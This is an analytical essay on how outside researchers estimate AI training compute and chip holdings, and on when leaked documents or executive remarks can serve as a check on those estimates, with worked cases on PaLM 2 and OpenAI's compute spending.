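# Leaks and Executive Remarks as Ground Truth for AI Compute Estimates

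## How outsiders estimate AI compute

Compute, or computing power, is the main physical input to modern AI. A company trains a model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips, and it needs more chips afterwards to serve the model to users. Most leading companies publish neither how much compute they used to train a model nor how many chips they have, so outside researchers estimate both from technical papers, financial accounts, electricity supply, test scores and press reports. Occasionally a leaked document, a podcast remark or a lawsuit exhibit provides relevant information, and people judge the estimate by it. How useful that comparison is depends a good deal on how the researchers made their estimate.

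Two estimators that come up often are Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI is a research organisation that maintains free public databases of AI models, chip sales and data centres. SemiAnalysis is an industry research firm with a newsletter on chips and AI infrastructure. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure*, it gave what it said were the size, training data and hardware of OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which OpenAI had published. The two are not fully independent, because Epoch uses chip prices from SemiAnalysis, among other sources, in its own counts.

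### An amount of work and a stock of machines

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them in the form 2e25, meaning 2 followed by 25 zeros. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5e26 FLOP.

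A chip stock is the number of AI chips that a company or the world has on a given date. Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began selling in late 2022. In January 2026 Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using each chip's peak rating for 8-bit arithmetic. The conversion is convenient but a bit crude, because an arithmetic rating leaves out memory and other things that affect performance in use. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

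Outsiders need more facts to estimate a company's training compute from its stock of chips, or its stock from its training compute. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1e15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, ten thousand H100s need about 110 days to perform 3.8e25 FLOP, and twenty thousand need about 55. A company also uses much of its stock for experiments and for serving users, so a large stock does not imply an equally large training run.

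A figure for "OpenAI's compute" could reasonably refer to the chips OpenAI owns or the chips it uses, because companies that develop models often rent their chips. Oracle, for instance, is one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch therefore keeps separate datasets of who owns chips and who uses them, as *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains.

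Developers used to publish enough for anyone to work out the training compute. That changed with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Some developers, including Meta, continued to publish details, but those building the most advanced models no longer do. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the notable models have no compute estimate. On a timeline of the leading models, none of the figures came directly from a company, and almost every model from the past year lacked even a crude estimate.

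### Three routes to a training estimate

When a developer reveals a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, researchers can simply count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process the token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

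Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8e25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. This estimate requires very little guesswork. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, the researcher has to count the active parameters, but a developer may disclose only the total. If a model trains on the same text more than once, the tokens in each pass count.

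The second route starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × rated speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short because they wait for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model that OpenAI said took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, by 125 trillion operations a second and by a utilization of 0.3 gives 8.1e21 FLOP. OpenAI supplied only the chip-days, and Epoch assumed both the utilization and the use of 16-bit arithmetic, which it reasoned a major company would have used in 2020. With a utilization of 0.5, the answer would be 1.35e22 FLOP. Because the result depends on such assumptions, Epoch prefers to count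 operations when it can.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from the cost of training instead of the number of chips and the training time. For Mistral Large, a French model, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's rental prices to get the chip time, which goes into the same formula. This adds an assumption about the price per chip-hour.

If a developer reveals nothing about a model's size, data or hardware, outsiders have to estimate its compute from its performance. In benchmark imputation, researchers collect standard test scores for models whose compute they know, and for each test fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then find the compute at which each curve reaches the undocumented model's score. Epoch AI uses the median across all available tests. It estimated 1.6e25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus this way, and in its own trials the method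 was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores makes recent models seem to have used more than they did when they are compared with older ones, because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out too late. It also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering and may not follow the same curve. Epoch warns users to exclude imputed figures from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, since the results would partly reproduce the curve used to impute them.

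In practice, researchers often combine these methods. Epoch's estimate of 5e25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra uses both benchmark imputation and known hardware details. Epoch also recommends combining imputed values with whatever else researchers know about the developer's computing resources. That seems sensible, but a training estimate may then already include an estimate of the company's chips, which would make later agreement between the two weaker evidence than it appears.

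### How wrong the estimates may be

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence class. Each class is a 90 percent range expressed as a factor, so "±3x" means between a third of the figure and three times the figure.

| Class | 90 percent range | Range around an estimate of 3e25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x | 1e25 to 9e25 | Reported figures, or a calculation in which only utilization is missing |
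| Likely | ±10x | 3e24 to 3e26 | A larger gap, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | ±31x | about 1e24 to 9e26 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

MedBERT, a small medical model, shows how missing details can move an estimate from the first class to the second. Its developers reported training on one V100 for one week, but not the precision of the arithmetic or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, and that alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry because the estimate relies on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run.

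Epoch assigns each model a single class, which describes the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its class suggests. Each class gives a 90 percent range, so if the classes are well calibrated, one value in ten should fall outside its range. Some errors should therefore exceed the factor of 30 that Ritchie describes as the maximum, which is about the edge of the widest class.

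### Counting chips from sales, spending and power

Nobody publishes a full register of AI chips, so outsiders start with the companies that sell them. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI begins with the company's reported quarterly revenue from computing products, which totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip generations, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors about each quarter's sales. It then divides each generation's revenue by an average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

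The price per chip is the main weakness in estimating chip counts from revenue. For the H100 in 2024, Epoch had analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000, reported by CNBC, and a SemiAnalysis figure of $20,000 to $23,000, quoted in the Financial Times. Some of the higher prices include the server as well as the chip. Epoch settled on $25,000 to $32,000, at which $10 billion of revenue could mean about 310,000 to 400,000 chips. It had raised that range partly to account for a sales total announced by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so Huang's total is not a fully independent check on Epoch's count.

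Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, then divides it by the production cost per chip plus Broadcom's margin to estimate the number of chips. For Amazon, Epoch relies mainly on a chip volume that Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts' estimates.

Estimating how many of the world's chips each company owns requires further inference. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it has not given each one's share. Epoch AI estimates the shares using figures from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against capital expenditure, the money that companies report spending on buildings and equipment. For example, the analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's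 data-centre revenue in 2024. Had that share stayed constant in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending's growth. Epoch thought this implausible and raised the share to about 13 percent, which is a reasonable judgement but not a measured figure.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from electricity. To calculate the power that a cluster draws, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power per chip, then by allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With allowances of 1.82 and 1.08, each one needs about 1,380 watts at the site. Dividing a site's power supply by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips it can support. A 100-megawatt site filled with H100s would hold roughly 73,000. The estimate depends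 on which chips are inside and whether the owner has installed all of them yet. Epoch estimates xAI's holdings from the operating capacity of xAI's data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its site-by-site tracking covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute by September 2026.

### The 10^25 line

Errors of this size matter partly because the EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models above 10^25 FLOP (also written 1e25) of training compute. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers know their own compute, but the public and anyone trying to count the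 models above the threshold need outsiders' estimates.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Epoch marks only one of them, Inflection-2, as having a compute figure reported directly by its developer. Eight have no figure, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Six have figures between 1.0e25 and 1.2e25 FLOP, so close to the threshold that an error well within Epoch's narrowest confidence class could put them below it. Epoch listed another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

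Forecasts based on these estimates are uncertain too. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) predicted, with a 90 percent range, that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to Epoch's database and sorted 2023's models by size relative to that year's largest, Gemini Ultra. For Gemini Ultra they used Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch had based on benchmark scores and hardware details. They wanted to help governments plan, since a regulator that expects too few models may not build the capacity to enforce its own rules.

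## What a disclosure needs before it can test an estimate

A model that outsiders estimate at 1.1e25 FLOP could be on either side of the EU's 1e25 threshold. More analysis of the same public information is unlikely to settle the question, so someone with inside knowledge has to disclose something. That disclosure is one more piece of evidence about the training run, and the person who made it may have been rounding, guessing or talking about something slightly different. Readers usually take the disclosed figure as ground truth, the value they treat as correct when they score the estimate, which is often a mistake.

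### Five conditions

A disclosure can test an estimate if:

1. the speaker was in a position to know the figure;
2. the figure measures the same quantity as the estimate;
3. it is precise enough that it could have contradicted the estimate;
4. the speaker would have paid some price for getting it wrong;
5. it is independent of the estimate.

Disclosures rarely meet all of these conditions. One that fails a condition can still be useful, but its agreement with an estimate is then weaker evidence for the estimate.

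Inflection-2.5 is a language model on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Its developers said they had used "40% of the compute of GPT-4". They knew how much compute they had used, but OpenAI had withheld the figure for GPT-4, so unless somebody told them privately, they were guessing GPT-4's compute.

Failures of the second condition are harder to notice, because people define "training" differently. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and the training of any pretrained model that the developer built in. It puts later fine-tuning in a separate column. An older guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, recommends leaving out the trial runs researchers use to adjust a design before settling on it. An executive asked what a model took to develop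 might well include those runs.

The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) includes a chart whose compute figures cover different training stages for different models. For the report's own small model, the figure covers pretraining, training on another model's outputs and supervised fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning. For a rival called VibeThinker 3B it covers a single stage, and for MiniCPM5 2B only the trillion tokens of a middle stage. The report explains these differences and calls its figure "an estimate, not a measured total". But someone who used a number from the chart to check an estimate of a whole training run could easily mistake the missing stages for an error in the estimate.

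Most remarks about cost are imprecise. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom, so two outsiders who had guessed 1.5e25 and 9e25 could both have claimed to be right.

The fourth condition is about incentives. Epoch's figures for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 draw partly on statements from the company and its founder, Elon Musk. Those statements may well be accurate. But xAI was competing for staff, customers and investment, and a big training run is good publicity, so a figure somewhat too high would probably have done it little harm. A company risks more by misstating a number in a securities filing.

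A disclosure must also be independent of the estimate it tests, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Inflection's remark fails this requirement too, at least once Epoch has converted it into a number. Epoch took the remark's "40% of GPT-4", multiplied its own GPT-4 estimate of 2.1e25 by 0.4, and got 8.4e24. Citing 8.4e24 in support of the GPT-4 estimate would be circular, because the two figures would agree perfectly whatever GPT-4's real compute was.

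### The estimate has to stand still

The estimator also has to publish the estimate, with a date and an error range, before the disclosure comes out. Readers need the date to tell whether the estimator had already heard the answer, and the range to tell whether a miss by a factor of three is a failure or an error the estimator expected. An estimate that meets this requirement is a frozen estimate.

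Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, similarly asks people who forecast AI progress to commit in advance to a fixed procedure for testing their methods against results. Costa also audited the evidence behind such forecasts, and froze the compute figures in use on 12 August 2026, mostly Epoch's, so that readers could reproduce the analysis even if the database later changed.

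Database users want the best current number, so maintainers should update an estimate when they hear a credible new figure. But the disclosure then becomes an input to the revised estimate, and nobody records how far off the old one was.

Epoch AI used disclosures as inputs to several estimates on its list. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 draws on details of Mistral Large, whose own figure rests on a known training cost. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the cost remark. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch reasoned upwards from a likely range for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Inflection-2.5, the developers' remark implied 8.4e24, but Epoch entered 1.0e25 because the developers had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2. This adjustment was sensible, and it also moved the model from below the 10^25 line onto it.

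Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have provided a test. Epoch imputed 3.6e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train", much like the remark about its successor. If the same conversion from dollars to FLOP holds, 3.6e25 is well inside the range implied by his remark, though the range is so wide that the test would have been easy to pass. Epoch's entry gives both the imputed figure and the remark but dates neither, so a reader can't tell whether Epoch made the estimate before the remark or took the remark into account.

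Replacing estimates after a disclosure probably hides the worst errors most thoroughly. An estimate that the disclosure roughly confirms can stay as it is, but one that turns out to be ten times too high gets replaced, and no record of the error remains unless somebody saved a copy.

### What the existing checks compared

Because there are few frozen estimates to score, researchers have mostly checked the accuracy of compute estimates in other ways. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled compute figures for 123 machine-learning systems and expected most of their estimates to be accurate "within a factor of about two". They based this on a few models whose developers had published enough detail for them to estimate compute twice, once by counting operations and once from chip time. Epoch AI's older guide reports that the two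 estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

That is decent evidence about one source of error. The chip-time method needs an assumption about utilization and the counting method doesn't, so a badly wrong assumption would have made their estimates differ. But both methods rely on what the developer published. If a paper left out a stage of training, both estimates would be too low and would still agree. The comparison was also possible only for unusually well-documented models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset leaned towards academic publications and had less on closed commercial systems. They also said that few people had suggested corrections since the data was released, which is only mildly reassuring because people who know the true figure for a closed model are usually not free to share it.

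Epoch AI's check on benchmark imputation came closer to a test. Epoch used leave-one-out validation, in which it removed a model whose compute it knew, fitted its curves to the remaining models, and compared the predicted compute with the known value. It did this for several models, and once removed the whole Llama 3 family at the same time. It reported an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0.

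| Model held out | Compute treated as true (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2x too high |
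| Llama 3.1 405B, with its family | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2x too high |

The seven errors in the table average a factor of 2.2, so the headline figure appears to rest on these seven predictions, two of which are for the same model. Five of the seven were too high. The method put Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above 10^25 FLOP when both were actually below it, which is a more serious error for a regulator than "a factor of 2.2" suggests.

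The values in the "true" column were not measured directly either. Llama's 3.8e25 is an estimate from counting operations, though a much firmer one. This matters little next to errors of a factor of two or three. It matters more that Epoch already knew every answer, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Meta had all released these models for anyone to download.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) provides a larger sample for a related quantity, the carbon emissions from training AI models. It compared its estimates with the totals developers had published for 292 models. About 74 percent of the estimates came within a factor of two and 82 percent within a factor of three. But the study first excluded disclosures judged unreliable and trimmed extreme outliers, so these percentages may leave out some of the largest errors. It could also check estimates only for models whose developers had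 chosen to publish their emissions.

### Which models get checked

Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, and all 35 had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every one released in 2026. Costa warns that the sample is not a census, so this proportion can't be generalized to all closed models. Costa still argues that analysts can't treat the gaps as random, because whether a figure exists depends on who made the model, how they released it and when.

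The gaps also affect the systems people most want to know about. The audit includes results for 26 systems, all closed, from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Only seven of the 26 also had a compute estimate.

Outsiders can usually work out even an open model's training compute, but they seldom have a full account from the developer to compare it with. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documentation of 41 open model releases against the criteria of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. Only two releases met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run, while 37 met the one for the size of the training data. Some of the releases that missed the compute criterion gave chip-hours or a compute budget but too little about the method or the stage of training. The documentation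 is not steadily improving either. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, Islam and Zaman counted six cases in which the newer model met a compute criterion that its predecessor had missed, and ten in which it missed one that its predecessor had met.

Many leading companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), although the EU AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers.

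Companies also choose which figures to disclose, and their choices can bias the public record. Suppose outsiders estimate the compute of ten closed models, and err high on five and low on five. If companies respond only when an estimate makes them look wasteful, the record will contain five corrections, all downwards, and the estimators will seem biased when they are not. If companies speak up only to advertise their scale, the record will be skewed upwards instead. Companies do have a motive to correct high estimates. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) urges AI providers to publish their emissions partly because this would replace "inflated external estimates". It cites a 2021 study by Patterson and colleagues, in which Google's own values for hardware and electricity lowered an estimate of training emissions 88-fold. That correction doesn't show how often outside estimates are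 too low, because a company has much less reason to publish when it has been underestimated.

Accuracy on open models may not carry over to closed ones. For counting operations, the arithmetic is the same for both, but a closed developer withholds the inputs. Benchmark imputation carries over only if closed developers get similar scores from similar compute, and there is reason to doubt that they do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models with a single benchmark and found that, relative to small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Because of progress shared across the industry,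 a score from late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023.

Epoch probably reduces the danger by using several benchmarks and only relatively efficient models. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency matters less among the very best models, where compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Still, leave-one-out validation can't detect a trick that only closed developers know, because none of the models Epoch reported holding out came from a closed developer. The factor of 2.2 also doesn't apply to reasoning models, which Epoch leaves out.

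A similar method for estimating model size has already run into this problem. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li asked models 1,400 obscure factual questions, on the theory that a model needs more parameters to store more facts. The method did well in leave-one-out validation on 93 open models, with a median error of 1.48x and 86 percent of estimates within a factor of three. Applied to successive versions of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus, it gave about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later versions decline to answer far more often, and the method counts a refusal as not knowing the answer, so Li does not believe that the models shrank. Li therefore treats such figures as lower bounds and claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy. The validation measured the method's accuracy on open models, but it couldn't reveal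 errors caused by the very different refusal behavior of the closed ones.

The factor of 2.2 seems close to a best case for closed models. Nobody has the data to say how much worse the typical case is.

### When a rough check is enough

These requirements may be stricter than a broad history of AI needs. In the data that Mertens and colleagues used, the compute behind the best-performing model grew about 5,000-fold in roughly two years, so a twofold or even fivefold error is small by comparison. Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each of their estimates by a random number between one half and two, refitted the trend many times, and still found that training compute since 2010 doubled about every six months. At that pace, a twofold error in a model's estimate misplaces it on the trend by only half a year.

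A vague disclosure can test a very uncertain estimate even if it is useless for testing a careful one. An estimate in Epoch's widest confidence class might run from 1e24 to 9e26 FLOP, and a remark like "a few tens of millions of dollars" rules out most of that range. A casual comment from somebody who knows is often enough to tell whether a model used 1e25 or 1e27 FLOP.

This argument holds for many purposes, and the precision a disclosure needs does depend on the question. The argument is weaker near a legal threshold, or for ranking companies whose models used similar amounts of compute. Random noise of the kind Sevilla and colleagues added also tends to cancel out over many models, but an error shared across models does not. If benchmark imputation overstates the compute of newer models, the trend will look too steep, however many models it includes.

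Missing models don't cancel out either. Epoch AI extrapolated from its data that around 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An order-of-magnitude forecast like this should hold up despite considerable error in individual figures, and the first date is nearly here. But Epoch can count only models that developers have announced and whose compute it can estimate, and in Costa's sample none of the closed models from 2026 had an estimate. If Epoch counts only 12 models by the start of 2027, growth may have slowed, or companies may just have stopped publishing enough information for their models to be counted.

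## Anonymous leaks and leaked documents

A company that keeps its compute secret from the public still has to record the figures for its engineers and investors, and some of those documents reach reporters. Readers seldom see the documents themselves, only a number or two in a news story with a brief description of their source. For leaked figures about AI companies, forgery has been less of a problem than readers not knowing exactly what the figures measured.

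How far to trust a leak depends partly on who produced the number and for whom.

| Kind of leak | Who could know the figure | Why somebody might leak it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal technical document | The engineers who trained the model, and colleagues with access to their files | Objections to the company's secrecy, or pride in the work | Whether the figures fit what the company has published about the model |
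| Financial papers for investors | The company's finance staff (investors know only what the company told them) | To build or damage confidence while the company is raising money | Whether revenue, costs and losses are consistent, and whether later filings agree |
| Unnamed person's account | Impossible to say without knowing the person's job | Almost anything | The outlet's record, and any later official figure |
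| Rival's estimate | Perhaps nobody at the rival, though it may hear things from shared suppliers | To look stronger by comparison | Evidence from elsewhere, such as data centres and spending |

The motive in a particular case is usually guesswork, because reporters protect their sources.

### PaLM 2's size and training text

Google announced the language model PaLM 2 in May 2023 without disclosing its size or how much text it was trained on. Google had been more open about the model's predecessor, PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 6,144 of Google's own chips, according to Synced's *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances* (2023). About a week after the announcement, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported, based on internal documents CNBC had viewed, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion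 parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens.

These two figures are enough to estimate training compute. Multiplying 6 by 340 billion parameters by 3.6 trillion tokens gives 7.3e24 FLOP. The same calculation for PaLM, which Google trained on 780 billion tokens, gives 2.5e24, so the new model took nearly three times as much compute. If the figures are right, a technical leak like this is about as useful as a developer's own publication.

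The figures fit Google's public statement that a training technique left PaLM 2 with fewer parameters than earlier models. This is a weak check, because anyone inventing a size for PaLM 2 would have read the same statement and picked a number below 540 billion. CNBC's record is somewhat better evidence, since it had reported earlier that the model was trained on 100 languages and Google confirmed that in its announcement.

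Google declined to comment on the parameter and token counts, and it does not appear to have confirmed them since. The AI newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2023) nevertheless listed both as "confirmed by CNBC". CNBC could confirm that a document contained the numbers, but not that they described the finished model, since only Google could do that.

The article also leaves some doubt about what the numbers describe. PaLM 2 came in four sizes, and CNBC did not say which had 340 billion parameters, though it was presumably the largest. It also did not say whether 3.6 trillion was the size of the text collection or the number of tokens the model processed. Readers can't tell from the article, though an engineer with the document probably could have. If Google trained on a collection of that size twice, the training compute was 1.5e25 FLOP, above the EU's 1e25 threshold rather than below it,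 but there is no particular reason to think it did.

### OpenAI's compute bill for 2024

Financial documents for investors have an advantage over most leaks because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. They can also be quite accurate about the near future. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and its S-1, the registration document it filed before selling shares to the public, later gave $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). However, accountants and compute researchers need different information from these figures.

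In September 2024 OpenAI shared documents with investors that journalists also saw. Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from the resulting reports in The Information and The New York Times:

- $3 billion for training compute
- $1.8 billion for inference compute, which runs finished models for users
- $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years"

Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts. If OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spread the cost evenly over two years, its 2024 accounts would show $1 billion. Epoch assumed a two-year period, so it doubled the $1 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. The total was $5 billion for research and development (R&D) compute.

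The phrase "multiple years" is compatible with longer periods too, and the total depends heavily on the choice.

| Amortization period | Research compute bought in 2024 | R&D compute | All compute, including inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the charge taken at face value) | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Two years (Epoch's assumption) | $2 billion | $5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Three years | $3 billion | $6 billion | $7.8 billion |
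| Five years | $5 billion | $8 billion | $9.8 billion |

Every row assumes that the whole charge was for compute bought in 2024, but some of it may have been for compute bought in 2023. If OpenAI had bought $0.5 billion of research compute in 2023 and also spread that cost over two years, $0.25 billion of the 2024 charge would be for that purchase. The 2024 purchases would then total $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

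The papers dated from September, so they also relied on a projection for the last quarter of the year. This probably matters less than the amortization period. If that quarter made up 40 percent of the $5.8 billion and OpenAI misjudged it by 25 percent, the annual total would be off by about $0.6 billion, whereas each extra year of amortization adds $1 billion.

Epoch checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue, which was around $3.7 billion in 2024. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent a total of well over $4 billion, and $1.8 billion of inference spending would leave a plausible margin of about 50 percent. These checks make it unlikely that the leaked figures were wildly wrong, but they are too coarse to distinguish $5.8 billion from $6.8 billion, and they provide no evidence about the amortization period.

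The uncertainty about amortization matters more for comparing companies than for Epoch's main conclusion. In Epoch's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went into the final training runs of released models. They wrote that "OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024", without mentioning that the figure assumes two years of amortization. The share would be 12 percent with no amortization and 6 percent with five years of it, so final training runs account for a small minority either way. But they also compared OpenAI with the Chinese developer Z.ai, whose share was 12.3 percent, and the difference between the two nearly disappears with no amortization. Denain and Wu themselves warned against reading much into the differences between companies.

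The same assumption seems to underlie a figure in Epoch AI's documentation on chip users, which lists OpenAI's "reported" cloud spending for 2024 as $6.8 billion. That is exactly the sum of 3, 1.8 and 2, so it probably includes the billion that Epoch added. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute that year, which is 37 percent of $6.8 billion but 43 percent of $5.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave the ratio for 2024 as just over 40 percent, which fits the lower total. The discrepancy is small, but a reader who saw only one of these pages would not know that an accounting assumption was involved.

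The spending figures cover only what OpenAI paid for, so they presumably also leave out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

### OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic

In April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI said its capacity, measured by the electrical power of its data centres, was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. It estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025 and projected that it would reach 3 or 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 or 8 GW by the end of 2027.

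OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already published the company's figures for 2024 and 2025 in January, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. So the main new information about existing capacity was OpenAI's guess about a competitor's capacity.

OpenAI had a fairly clear motive for making the comparison. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) noted that both companies were considering public share offerings and that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model called Mythos. It is unknown who passed the memo to reporters, though OpenAI may not have minded the publicity. According to Quartz (2026), when Bloomberg and CNBC asked Anthropic for comment, it pointed them to its finance chief's remarks about a new deal with Google and Broadcom. Those remarks neither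 confirmed nor corrected the 1.4 GW figure.

Articles soon repeated the guess without labeling it as one. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* stated that Anthropic "had 1.4 gigawatts" in 2025, and Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* said that Anthropic had "reported" the figure.

#### Three-quarters or two-fifths

The memo's figures put Anthropic at about 75 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Reported cloud spending for that year gives a ratio of only 42 percent, with Anthropic at $6.8 billion and OpenAI at $16.3 billion.

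The spending figure for Anthropic is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate breakdown of the company's costs, Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion figure for training from The Information. It calculated another $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue, which brings the total to the same $6.8 billion. The calculation treats everything Anthropic spent delivering its product as compute, and Epoch called its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative".

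Epoch AI suggested several ways in which both ratios could be right. One is timing, since the spending figure covers the whole year while the capacity figure is for the last day. If OpenAI's capacity grew evenly from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during 2025, it averaged 1.25 GW, and OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. At that price, Anthropic's $6.8 billion would have bought an average of only 0.52 GW. Anthropic could still have finished the year with 1.4 GW if much of it came online in the last few months.

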